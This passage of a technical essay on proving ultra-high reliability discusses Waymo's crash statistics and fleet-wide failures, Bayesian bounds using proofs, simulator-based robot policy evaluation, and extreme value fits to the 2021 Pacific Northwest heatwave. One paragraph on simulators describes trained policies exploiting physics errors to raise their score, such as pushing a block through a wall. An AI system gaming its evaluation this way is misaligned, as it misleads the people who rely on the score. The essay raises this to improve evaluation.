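After 1,000 clean hours, the system has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000 and about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the next billion. So anyone who is confident of a billion hours after such a test must have been almost as confident before it. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) explains that the earlier paper was a response to real requirements for fewer than one failure in a billion hours.

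Standards bodies have not solved this problem. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing of software at its most demanding safety level, but another part of the standard recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### What 271 million miles have settled

By the end of June 2026, robotaxis from Alphabet's Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock had calculated. Waymo compares its crashes in five metropolitan areas with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The approximate counts below are calculated from the crash reductions it publishes.

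| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |

Even a count as small as three is informative. If Waymo's true rate were high enough to produce an average of eight serious crashes over this distance, the chance of seeing three or fewer would be about 1 in 20, and eight is only about a seventh of the human figure. The data are therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than average drivers on the streets where they operate.

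Waymo's 271 million miles do not settle how its death rate compares with that of human drivers. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, so even a perfect record would fall just short of 95% confidence. Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it reports them only as part of broader categories.

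With so few deaths expected, the answer can also depend on how the analyst classifies one of them. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man and sent him into a driverless Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's comparison does not yet include Dallas. If it did, this death would count under a rule that includes every crash regardless of fault, but probably not under one that includes only deaths the Waymo caused.

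Waymo chose the methods behind these comparisons, but it uses crash reports it must file with federal regulators, and it publishes the data so others can repeat the analysis. It adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but not for the time of day. It also assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported to police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

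Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an outside review, supports the overall picture. It examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or inflated an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind.

The same review describes a crash that the comparison probably leaves out. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, though the car was not qualified for freeways, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. About two minutes later, an SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police statistics don't count untouched vehicles driven by people either. This makes the comparison fairer, but a Waymo can help cause a serious crash that is not counted in Waymo's total.

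### Many cars in one blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's engineers had foreseen dark traffic lights and designed the cars to treat them as four-way stops. The cars passed through more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm its choice, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the blackout caused a spike in these requests. The cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers.

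A table of crashes would not show the problems Waymo had during San Francisco's power outages. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* cites 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections and says Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty for its whole fleet. It also reports that cars lost contact with the company when the mobile network failed, so the backlog may only partly explain the stoppages. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) recounts that the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive to say one car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire.

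A system can work well for millions of miles and then jam. Suppose 70 workers each take a minute to answer a request, and 2,500 cars each send one an hour. That makes about 42 requests a minute, and the workers can handle 70. Now suppose a blackout causes 500 of the cars to send a request every five minutes. The total rises to about 133 a minute, and the queue grows by more than 60 every minute. Every car is still behaving as its designers intended, and the mistake would be assuming that the cars' requests were independent.

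Robotaxis also blocked each other during the blackout, according to a post from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law. The post warns against treating each vehicle as independent.

This type of failure should be counted per blackout, regardless of how far the cars drive during it. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one blackout in ten jams the streets, a company would need 29 blackouts without a jam. Few cities would have that many. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Philip Koopman argues that regulators should respond to the failure by demanding some proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake.

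### One fault in thousands of cars

A software fault can affect many cars at once, even without a blackout. In April 2026 an empty Waymo slowed at a flooded stretch of road, then drove into the water. The recall that followed covered 3,791 vehicles, all of which regulators estimated had the defect, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. In June Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles that could drive into closed construction zones on freeways. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* mentions at least 13 such incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco.

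Adding more cars does not test for such a fault unless they encounter the conditions that trigger it. Statisticians have a standard correction for trials that come in groups. If each group contains m trials whose outcomes have a correlation of r, then n trials are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With groups of 1,000 miles and a correlation of just 0.01, Waymo's 271 million miles would be worth about 25 million. Nobody has published the true correlation, and it surely differs between types of failure. For ordinary injury crashes, even this correction would leave about 17 against 93, which is still a clear difference. For rare events that affect a whole city, the correction could be far larger.

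An advantage of shared software is that a company can repair every car at once. Waymo sent an interim update to its whole fleet on the day of the flood incident. But each update also changes the system, so the earlier miles were driven with a different version.

Strictly speaking, the count of failure-free miles returns to zero whenever the software changes. Understanding AI estimates that Waymo drove more than 100 million miles in the seven months to mid-March 2026. At about that pace, Waymo would have to leave its software unchanged for roughly 19 months to cover 275 million miles, though a larger fleet would get there sooner.

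Waymo combines the miles driven by all versions of its system. It points out that separating them by version would weaken the statistics, that researchers have long pooled different versions of safety technology, and that it assesses each new release separately before deployment. Pooling makes sense for estimating how many crashes the cars have prevented so far, but using the same figures to predict the latest version's performance also requires assuming that this version is no worse than earlier ones.

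The freeway incidents show why a company cannot assume that even a repair has worked. Waymo suspended freeway rides in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, issued the recall in June and resumed the rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed construction zone south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic, Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. California banned the cars from its freeways on 11 November, and the state's regulator noted that the latest incidents happened after Waymo's corrective actions, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

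Waymo says the construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries, and its benchmark for human drivers excludes freeways. An analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. That rate can fall even while the cars have a known and dangerous fault that the company has twice failed to prevent.

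### Adding a proof to a clean record

Ord and colleagues' formula allows for a flawed safety argument by including the chance of disaster if the argument is wrong, which is hard to estimate. Trials without failures can put an upper limit on how much that term contributes.

Let p be the probability of a certain class of failure in each trial, and let θ (theta) be the probability, judged before the trials, that p is exactly zero. A proof is a reason to give θ a high value. Suppose for the moment that if p is not zero, it has one particular value. After n clean independent trials, Bayes' rule gives the expected probability of failure in the next trial:

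E = (1 − θ) p (1 − p)ⁿ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The denominator is the total probability of a clean record. A system that cannot fail always produces a clean record, and one that can fail produces it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The numerator includes only systems that can fail, and multiplies by p, the chance of failing next time.

To find a limit that holds for every p:

1. The denominator is never smaller than θ.
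2. The expression p(1 − p)ⁿ is largest when p = 1/(n + 1), where it is about 1/(en). Here e is the constant 2.718.
3. Therefore E is at most about (1 − θ)/(θen).

If p could have many values, the numerator would contain an average of p(1 − p)ⁿ over them. That average cannot exceed the maximum of p(1 − p)ⁿ, so the limit still holds.

With θ = 0.9 and 10,000 clean trials, the limit is about 4 in a million. Without a proof, someone who considered every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely would expect a failure probability of 1/(n + 2), or about 100 in a million. They would need nearly 250,000 clean trials to reach 4 in a million.

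The worst case is a failure that occurs about once in n trials. A much more common failure would probably have shown up already, and a much rarer one adds little to the risk. The method assumes so little about p because an unsupported assumption can greatly lower the estimate. If we kept θ = 0.9 but treated every non-zero value of p as equally likely, which nobody has evidence for, the expected failure probability would be about one in a billion. That is thousands of times lower than the worst case, because this prior gives very little weight to failures rare enough not to appear in 10,000 trials.

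Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Andrey Povyakalo, Xingyu Zhao and others developed this approach, which they call *conservative Bayesian inference*. Experts supply a few beliefs they can defend, such as θ, and the calculation assumes the worst case for everything else.

The result is quite sensitive to θ. The table gives the expected number of failures per million trials after 10,000 failure-free trials. The last column comes from maximising E exactly, without the simplification in step 1.

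| θ | Simple limit | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 37 | 28 |
| 0.1 | 331 | 110 |

Lowering θ from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the limit ninefold. Having the proof is then equivalent to having about three times as many clean trials, instead of 25 times as many. At θ = 0.1, the exact worst case is slightly higher than the figure for someone with no proof and a uniform prior. This comparison slightly understates the proof's value, because a uniform prior is not a worst case.

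A proof helps most with long periods of use, because counting clean trials alone can never give a minimum chance of survival that holds for any number of future trials. After 10,000 clean trials, someone with the uniform prior gives the system only about a 1% chance of surviving the next million. With θ = 0.9, the chance is at least 90% for any number of future trials, because a clean record can only strengthen the belief that the failure is impossible.

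### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and John Rushby define a system's *probability of perfection* as the chance that it will never fail. They used it to avoid the difficulty that Butler and Finelli had found with separately written programs.

Suppose a car has complicated driving software, A, and a simple emergency braking program, B, which is small enough to verify. A crash of a certain type requires both to fail. Whether A and B fail on the same occasions is very hard to measure, because a difficult situation may defeat both. But B can fail only if it is imperfect, and its perfection was settled when its developers finished it, whatever situation the car meets today. So if we know the two probabilities,

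P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

If A fails in 1 situation in 10,000 and B has a 1-in-100 chance of being imperfect, the chance that both fail in a given situation is at most one in a million. Engineers can estimate A's failure rate by testing and B's chance of being imperfect by examining the proof.

Multiplying the two numbers does not remove every form of dependence, because the experts may be wrong about both for the same reason. For example, if they misunderstood how often roads are icy, that would affect both the tests of A and the assumptions behind B. The true risk could then be higher than the product of their two estimates.

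### What θ has to cover

Doubts about anything in the trusted computing base reduce θ, and so does the possibility that everyone has overlooked some way of failing. The calculation therefore includes unknown unknowns and shows how much they affect the result, but somebody still has to choose the value of θ.

Defining the class of failure more narrowly can justify a higher θ. An engineer might be 90% sure that a car cannot hit the one in front as long as both stay within the stated braking limits. But the proof doesn't cover any other type of crash. If the only evidence against those is the same 10,000 failure-free trials, the expected probability of some failure is still about 100 in a million under the uniform prior, much the same as with no proof.

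The wider claim, that the car cannot cause any crash, would make the 4-in-a-million figure more useful, but nobody could defend θ = 0.9 for that claim. If the software is known to miss one icy stretch in a thousand, failure is possible and θ is zero. For road vehicles, Zhao and colleagues therefore replace perfection with a very low failure rate that the engineers are fairly confident they have achieved. The limit then rises by that rate, provided the rate is small compared with 1/n.

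Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in three verified distributed systems, but they found bugs elsewhere in all three. This supports a much higher θ for a protocol than for a complete server, but three examples are too few to establish a θ of 0.9. By the same rule as for the blackouts, it would take 29 comparable proofs that had all held up to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in ten fails.

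Dependence between trials also matters here, because the formula still includes n. If 10,000 trials provide only as much evidence as 100 independent ones, the limit for θ = 0.9 rises from 4 in a million to about 400 in a million.

One failure of the supposedly impossible kind reduces θ to zero for that version of the system, however many trials without a failure came before it. The developers can repair the fault and argue for a new θ, but they have to explain why their confidence in the previous version was wrong.

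## Robot policies tested in simulators

Robots that handle objects have no record comparable to that of Waymo's cars, which grows whenever they carry a passenger. A robot's *policy* is the program that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, note that most studies judge a policy on roughly 20 to 40 real trials. Even 40 trials without a failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 7%. A simulator can run thousands of trials without breaking anything, but only in a world that somebody has modelled.

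### What a simulator contains

*Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (Zhang, Sha and colleagues, 2025) divides a simulator into two parts. The dynamics model computes the next state of the world from the current state and the robot's action, s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t). The appearance model computes the images the robot's cameras would show in a given state, o_t = g(s_t). The policy uses those images to choose the next action, and the loop repeats.

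Physics simulators usually treat solid objects as rigid bodies, which have a mass and a shape but never bend. At each step, the program finds which bodies touch, pushes apart any that overlap, and uses a friction coefficient to calculate whether touching bodies slide. These rules are structural priors that keep a simulated mug from vanishing or floating away. Simulators also leave out some real physical effects. For example, many simulators of soft objects attach the object to the gripper once it closes, so a clumsy grasp can never slip. Zhang and colleagues call this practice common but unrealistic, and their own simulator holds objects by friction alone.

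Other errors come from the calculation. If a simulator updates positions 100 times a second, an object moving at 5 m/s jumps 5 cm at a time and can pass through a 1 cm wall without touching it. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, so a policy can learn to exploit such an error, for example by pushing a block through the wall if that is the quickest way to the target. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), which describes the robot company's simulated benchmark, warns that a high score may reflect only how well a policy exploits the simulator.

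### A delay missing from the simulator

In *Sim-to-Real* (2018), Tan, Zhang and colleagues used a simulator to teach Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, to trot and gallop. They report that policies that work in simulation often oscillate and then fail on a real robot. A major cause was delay, which ordinary simulators leave out. On a real robot, motor commands take time to have an effect and sensor readings take time to arrive, so the policy responds to a situation that has already changed.

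A toy example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a joint is out of position by an amount e, and at each step the policy corrects a fraction k of the error. Without delay,

e_{t+1} = e_t − k e_t,

so k = 1 removes the whole error in one step. Nothing is faster, so training in the simulator will favour it. If the sensor readings are one step old, the rule becomes

e_{t+1} = e_t − k e_{t−1}.

With k = 1 and a starting error of 1, the error now cycles forever through 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1. With k = 1.2, the swings grow with each cycle, although the same policy would settle quickly in the simulator.

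The first equation has no term for delay, so it assumes there is none without anyone having to write that down. Control engineers have long known about delays, so this was not an unknown unknown for the field, but a team that had never thought about them would discover the problem only by running the robot. Tan and colleagues added delay and a better motor model to their simulator and varied its settings during training. Both gaits then worked on the real robot. Before calibrating its real and simulated arms against each other, X Square Robot measured the delays in both and found them comparable.

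### Domain randomisation

Varying the simulator's settings during training is called *domain randomisation*. It works as follows:

1. Engineers list properties in which the simulator may differ from reality, such as friction, mass, delay and lighting.
2. They choose a range for each one, for example a delay of zero to two steps.
3. Before each simulated trial, the program draws a value for each property at random from its range.
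4. The policy trains on a great many such trials, and scores well only if it works across the ranges.

In the toy example, the error dies away if k is below 2 with no delay, below 1 with a delay of one step, and below about 0.62 with a delay of two. Training on all three delays would push k below 0.62. A policy with k = 0.5 would then pass every randomised trial but fail on a robot with a delay of three steps, where the limit is about 0.45.

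Wider ranges help, and can even cover causes that nobody imagined, but only if the simulator has a variable for the effect. A policy that has practised on very slippery objects may cope with an oily one, just as a low b_min in the safe-distance rule allows for slime eels. But if the simulated table cannot move, varying the friction or lighting will not prepare a policy for a table with a loose leg.

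What a test measures also depends on what it varies. The X2Real benchmark can vary the appearance of the scene, the task (including the objects and instructions) and the robot's hardware. In the tasks that test manipulation skill, it varies only the appearance, so those tests don't show what happens when an object is heavier or more slippery than usual. Variation does expose weaknesses. In the simulator, the best policy X Square Robot tested succeeded in 53.9% of trials under conditions like those in its training data and in 34.3% under new ones.

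### Running the same policies in simulation and on hardware

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that write programs for robots, lists the link between simulation and reality among the things reports rarely state. Several recent studies have measured this link by running the same policies in both.

Three of these studies replace the physics program with a learned video model. The model takes the current camera images and the robot's next movements, and generates the images that should follow. The policy responds to those images, and the cycle repeats. Such a video model is a *world model*, a description of how the environment responds to a system's actions, and some researchers hope to base formal guarantees on world models. Engineers don't need to build a 3D copy of every object, but nothing in the video model strictly requires objects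 to persist. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another.

Choromanski and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted the company's Veo 2 video model and compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) started from the first camera images of trials on RoboArena, a leaderboard of real robot tests, and let a video model generate the rest. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model for each task on about 600 short recordings of robot movement, which one person collected in around six hours. Zhang and colleagues kept explicit physics, representing soft objects as networks of masses and springs that they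 fitted to videos of a person handling the objects.

| Study | Policies | Tasks and trials | Correlation between simulated and real scores | Simulated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | 8 versions of one policy | 5 tasks, 80 combinations of scene and instruction | Strong | Too low |
| Jeon and colleagues | 8 | 4,186 simulated runs | 0.989 | Compared only by correlation and rank |
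| Wang and colleagues | 4 types, at several stages of training | 4 tasks, 20 starting arrangements each | Strong | Slightly too high in 3 tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | 4 types, at several stages of training | 3 tasks | Strong | Close to real ones |

X Square Robot reports a correlation of 0.84 for a policy trained only on real data.

These are good results for a developer who wants to know which of two policies is better. They are less informative about how often a policy fails, because correlation does not measure bias. If three policies succeed in 20%, 30% and 40% of simulated trials and in 60%, 75% and 90% of real ones, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the simulated rates are less than half the real ones. The direction of the bias also varies between studies, so there is no standard correction.

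Some of the correlations rest on very few points. Choromanski and colleagues also tested one policy under four kinds of change: a new background, small distracting toys, large distracting toys, and an unfamiliar object to handle. The model ranked the kinds of change by difficulty fairly accurately, with a correlation of 0.86. But with four points, the usual 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to nearly 1.

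Jeon and colleagues also edited their starting images to show places such as a mine tunnel, a nuclear facility and the inside of a spacecraft. The policies' scores in these scenes correlated with the leaderboard at 0.970, which they take to imply that the method could support reliable evaluation before robots go to such places. However, the leaderboard records trials in ordinary surroundings, so the result shows only that the edited scenery hardly changed the ranking in the video model. If dust and darkness would change the ranking in a real mine, the high correlation would be a sign that the model had failed to capture their effects.

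Each run also needs a judge to decide whether it succeeded. Jeon and colleagues used GPT-4o, an AI model, and told it to separate the policy's mistakes from errors in the video, such as a disappearing object. Giving partial credit for progress made before an error improved the rank correlation with the leaderboard from 0.922 to 0.970. But a judge with these instructions could also attribute one of the policy's mistakes to the video. Li and colleagues cite a benchmark on which the best of thirteen AI judges of robot trials had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5.

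### Correcting the simulator with real trials

Badithela and colleagues accept that the simulator is biased and set out to measure the bias. Their method, SureSim, runs a small number of trials both on the robot and in simulation, and a much larger number in simulation only. It then estimates

real performance = mean simulated result + mean (real − simulated) over the paired trials.

The test used a policy that had learned to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate, and now had to handle other objects. Each trial was scored from 0 (no grasp) to 1 (complete success). In sets of 60 paired objects, the average score was 0.246 on the robot and 0.188 in simulation, so the simulator underestimated the score by 0.058. Across all 760 objects, paired and unpaired, the simulated average was about 0.175. The estimated average on the robot is therefore 0.175 + 0.058, or about 0.23.

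Whether this beats using the real trials alone depends on how closely the paired results agree. Let Y be the real result and F the simulated one, with the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ. Then

Var(Y − F) = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

For a pass-or-fail test that the policy passes half the time, σ² is 0.25. If the correlation between simulated and real results is 0.9, their difference has a variance of only 0.05, so a fifth as many real trials would give about the same precision, provided that simulated runs are plentiful. The benefit disappears when the correlation falls to 0.5. At 0.4 the variance is 0.30, and the team would do better to ignore the simulator.

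The paper reports three cases, two of them with π₀, a general-purpose robot policy that the team had trained further on seven objects.

| Case | Correlation on paired trials | Variance of real results | Variance of the difference | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, new objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
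| π₀, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

These correlations are lower than those in the earlier table partly because they compare individual objects and positions instead of averages for whole policies, where much of the luck in single trials cancels out.

In the low-correlation case, the difference between real and simulated results varied twice as much as the real results themselves, and no version of SureSim did better than real trials alone. This was true even of a hedged version, which reserves a quarter of the permitted error for an interval based only on real trials. Badithela and colleagues advise developers to check that the difference varies less than the real results before they invest in large-scale simulation. A poor simulator makes SureSim's interval wider but not invalid, so the guarantee does not depend on the simulator being accurate.

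SureSim depends on the objects being random draws from one population. The paper acknowledges that its experiments only approximate this. No library matches thousands of real objects with 3D models, so the paired objects were about 120 real items, mostly toy kitchenware, and the extra simulated objects came from another collection. With four starting positions, π₀ scored 0.820 in simulation on the paired objects and 0.772 on the extra ones. SureSim's estimate would then be about 0.78, although the robot averaged 0.825 in the real trials. The gap may be due to chance, or the extra objects may be harder.

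### Failures too rare for paired trials

The two π₀ cases differ only in whether they include a fourth starting position, which was harder both in simulation and on the robot. Leaving it out reduced the correlation from 0.59 to about zero, so much of the original correlation came from the difficulty of that position. In the other three positions, the robot's average score was 0.983, and the simulator gave no useful information about where the robot would lose the remaining points. A company might want to deploy a policy this good, and rare failures matter most in such policies.

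Suppose a simulator is perfect except that it omits one effect that makes the real robot fail once in 10,000 trials. The chance of seeing that failure is 0.6% in 60 paired trials and about 15% in 1,600. Even if it appeared, a single failure would hardly change the correlation between simulated and real success rates across policies that differ by tens of percentage points. The simulator could therefore pass every comparison described here and still lack the effect.

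More simulation does not help. Badithela and colleagues increased the number of extra simulated runs for π₀ to 50,000 by reusing objects, but the interval stopped narrowing within the first 5,000 because the differences on the 60 paired trials limited how narrow it could get. By the 3/n rule, even if the simulator missed no failures in 60 pairs, that would only show that it misses failures in fewer than 5% of trials. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 trials on the robot, which would make the simulator much less necessary.

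### Searching a video model for unsafe behaviour

Engineers can also use a simulator to look for failures, which they then check on the robot. Choromanski and colleagues edited images of a robot's workspace to include hazards, and used the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro to select scenes in which the danger was clear only from the picture and the instruction together. They then ran a Gemini Robotics policy in the video model.

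In one scene, the simulated robot was told to grab a red block quickly while a person's hand was close to it, and the robot touched the hand. In another, it was told to close an open laptop with a pair of scissors lying on it, and it closed the lid on the scissors. The team rebuilt both scenes with real props, and the real robot did the same things.

This use of a simulator requires much less accuracy. Once the real robot has closed a laptop on a pair of scissors, the video's accuracy no longer matters. If the video model had shown no unsafe behaviour, the conclusion that the policy was safe would have depended entirely on the model's accuracy, and the paper does not measure how many real hazards the model misses. Choromanski and colleagues say that their model still has difficulty simulating contact, particularly with small objects, and robots do most of their damage through contact. Each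 run also lasted only eight seconds, too short to show what happens after a robot puts a plastic bowl on a warm stove.

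## Extreme value theory and the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave

A count of failures ignores near misses. Even if a robot arm has never hit anyone, its closest approaches to people are evidence about the risk of a collision. *Extreme value theory* is the branch of statistics that extrapolates from the worst values on record to worse ones. Engineers use it to decide how high to build a sea wall or how much heat a power grid must withstand. It produces an empirical tail estimate, but the form of the fitted curve is a structural prior because it comes from a theorem rather than the data.

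### Block maxima and exceedances

Statisticians can pick out extremes in two ways. One is to divide the record into equal blocks, such as years, and keep only the highest value in each. To these *block maxima* they fit the *generalised extreme value distribution* (GEV), which gives the chance that a block's maximum is at most z as

exp{−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}.

The location μ sets the general level of the maxima, and the scale σ sets how widely they vary. The shape parameter ξ controls the tail. If ξ is negative, no maximum can exceed μ − σ/ξ. If ξ is zero or positive, there is no upper limit, but the probability of higher maxima falls exponentially when ξ is zero and much more slowly when it is positive.

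The other way is to keep every value above a high threshold u. These *exceedances* follow, approximately, a *generalised Pareto distribution*. Once a value has passed u, the chance that it does so by more than x is

(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ),

or e^(−x/σ) when ξ is zero. The scale σ differs from the one for block maxima, but ξ is the same. For σ = 1, the formula gives these probabilities:

| ξ | Beyond x = 1 | Beyond x = 3 | Beyond x = 10 |
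|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.35 | 0.028 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.050 | 0.000045 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.095 | 0.004 |

In a record of 50 exceedances, we would expect 17, 18 or 20 to lie beyond x = 1, depending on ξ, and about one, three or five beyond x = 3. Chance alone could easily produce differences of that size, so all three curves might fit the data well. But exceeding x = 10 is impossible with ξ = −0.1, while with ξ = 0.2 it is about 90 times as likely as with ξ = 0.

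The usual formula for the standard error of ξ is (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of exceedances. If the true value of ξ is 0 and k is 50, the standard error is 0.14, and a typical 95% interval runs from about −0.28 to 0.28. Halving its width would take four times as many exceedances.

### When the limit theorems hold

*Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (2025) states the classic theorem for block maxima. If the rescaled maximum of a block of independent values from a single distribution approaches a limiting distribution as the block grows, that limit must be a generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution. A matching theorem gives the generalised Pareto distribution for excesses over a threshold as the threshold rises.

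The theorem therefore requires independent values, a single unchanging distribution, and a limit that exists. Most textbook distributions have such a limit, though a few, such as the Poisson, do not. Statisticians have extended the theorem to series in which neighbouring values depend on each other, as daily temperatures do, provided the dependence fades between values further apart in time.

In practice the blocks must also be long enough, and the theorem doesn't specify how long. The normal distribution has no upper limit, and the distribution of its maxima converges to one with ξ = 0, but very slowly. For the highest of 90 independent normal values, roughly one for each day of a summer, a curve with ξ ≈ −0.13 fits better. That curve has an upper limit about 5.2 standard deviations above the mean, which values from the normal distribution would exceed about once in 140,000 summers. A negative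 ξ therefore doesn't prove that there is a physical upper limit.

### A region hotter than its upper limit

At the end of June 2021, extreme heat hit the Pacific Northwest of the United States and western Canada. The village of Lytton in British Columbia reached 49.6 °C, 4.6 degrees above Canada's previous record (Pasche, Wider et al., 2024, *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events*). The hottest weeks of the year usually come a month later. The heat killed an estimated 619 people in British Columbia alone.

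In *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022) averaged the temperature over a region that includes Portland, Seattle and Vancouver, and took the hottest day of each year. They fitted a GEV to these annual maxima up to 2020, letting μ rise with global temperature but keeping σ and ξ constant.

The curve fit those years very well. Its shape parameter ξ was about −0.4, and its upper limit was 35.5 ± 1.3 °C. In 2021 the region reached 39.7 °C, compared with a previous record of 34.0 °C.

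Taken literally, the fitted curve gave the heatwave a probability of zero. Its margin of error did not correct this, because Philip and colleagues calculated it by refitting the curve to resampled data from the same years, none of which had heat like that of 2021. In Ord and colleagues' formula, all the risk of such a heatwave came from the possibility that the model was wrong.

Bercos-Hickey, O'Brien and Wehner (2022), in *Anthropogenic Contributions to the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave*, repeated the analysis at individual American weather stations, using data from 1950 to 2020. Most of the heatwave's highest temperatures were again above the fitted limits. In goodness-of-fit tests, the p-values were generally above 0.2 without 2021, giving no reason to reject the GEV, but fell below 0.05 when 2021 was included.

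The test therefore signaled a problem only after the heatwave. Bercos-Hickey and colleagues call the earlier p-values strong evidence for a GEV distribution. That seems to overstate the evidence, because with 71 maxima per station, such a test mostly checks the middle of the distribution and has almost no data in the upper tail.

### Including the heatwave in the fit

Analysts usually leave the event that prompted their study out of the data they fit. Suppose the world contains 100 regions the size of the Pacific Northwest, with independent weather. A heatwave with a *return period* of 1,000 years, meaning a 1-in-1,000 chance in any year, will occur in one of them about every ten years. If analysts always study the region that has just had a heatwave and include that event, they will overstate how often the region has such heat. But leaving it out discards the most informative observation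 in the record.

Philip and colleagues tried two compromises. In one, they left 2021 out of the data but rejected any curve under which that year's heatwave was impossible. This moved ξ to about −0.2. With σ at about 1.7 °C, the distance from μ to the upper limit grew from roughly 4 °C to 8.5 °C. The new curve fitted the earlier years noticeably worse and still gave the heatwave a return period of at least 10,000 years.

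In the other, they treated 2021 as an ordinary member of the data. The estimated return period was about 1,000 years, with a 95% lower bound of 100 years. The interval for ξ ran from −0.5 to 0, so it remained unclear whether an upper limit exists. They used this estimate in their conclusions, partly because they had chosen the exact region for its population and terrain as well as its heat. However, they considered none of the fits fully satisfying.

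Bercos-Hickey and colleagues argue that a curve that fits this badly deserves little confidence. Instead, they ran regional weather models of the heatwave with and without global warming, and estimated that warming had made it 0.8 to 1 °C hotter. This method doesn't require fitting the tail of a distribution, but it can't show how often such a heatwave will occur.

### Pooling neighbouring stations

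A single station provides only one maximum a year, but records from neighbouring stations can be used too. In *Explaining the unexplainable*, Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023) fitted data from 438 American stations together, covering 1950 to 2020. They compared four models, each extending the previous one.

| What the model includes | Stations where 2021 exceeded the fitted limit |
|---|---|
| Each station alone, with greenhouse gases | Over 38% |
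| Also El Niño, drought and urban growth | 28% |
| Also parameters that vary smoothly across the map | 10.3% |
| Also extremal dependence | 3.4% |

*Extremal dependence* is the tendency of different places to have extremes at the same time. For two stations, statisticians measure it by the chance that one exceeds a very high level, such as the threshold for its hottest 1% of years, given that the other exceeds its own. If that chance does not shrink to zero as the level rises, the stations remain linked in even the most extreme events.

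Ignoring this link exaggerates the amount of evidence. Ten stations with 71 years each supply 710 maxima, but one heatwave may account for ten of them. If the correlation between stations were 0.5, the correction for grouped trials used for Waymo's miles would reduce the 710 maxima to the equivalent of about 129 independent ones.

The improvement is impressive because the fit used no maxima from 2021. With the fullest model, the 95% intervals for the upper limits also included the 2021 temperatures at every station. However, Zhang and colleagues designed the model after the heatwave, to make it easier to explain. Removing the yes-or-no variable for urban growth raised the final figure from 3.4% to 9.4%. The calculation also uses the drought index for summer 2021, which depends partly on temperature, so it may include some information about the heatwave itself. None of the stations are in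 British Columbia, where the heat was worst.

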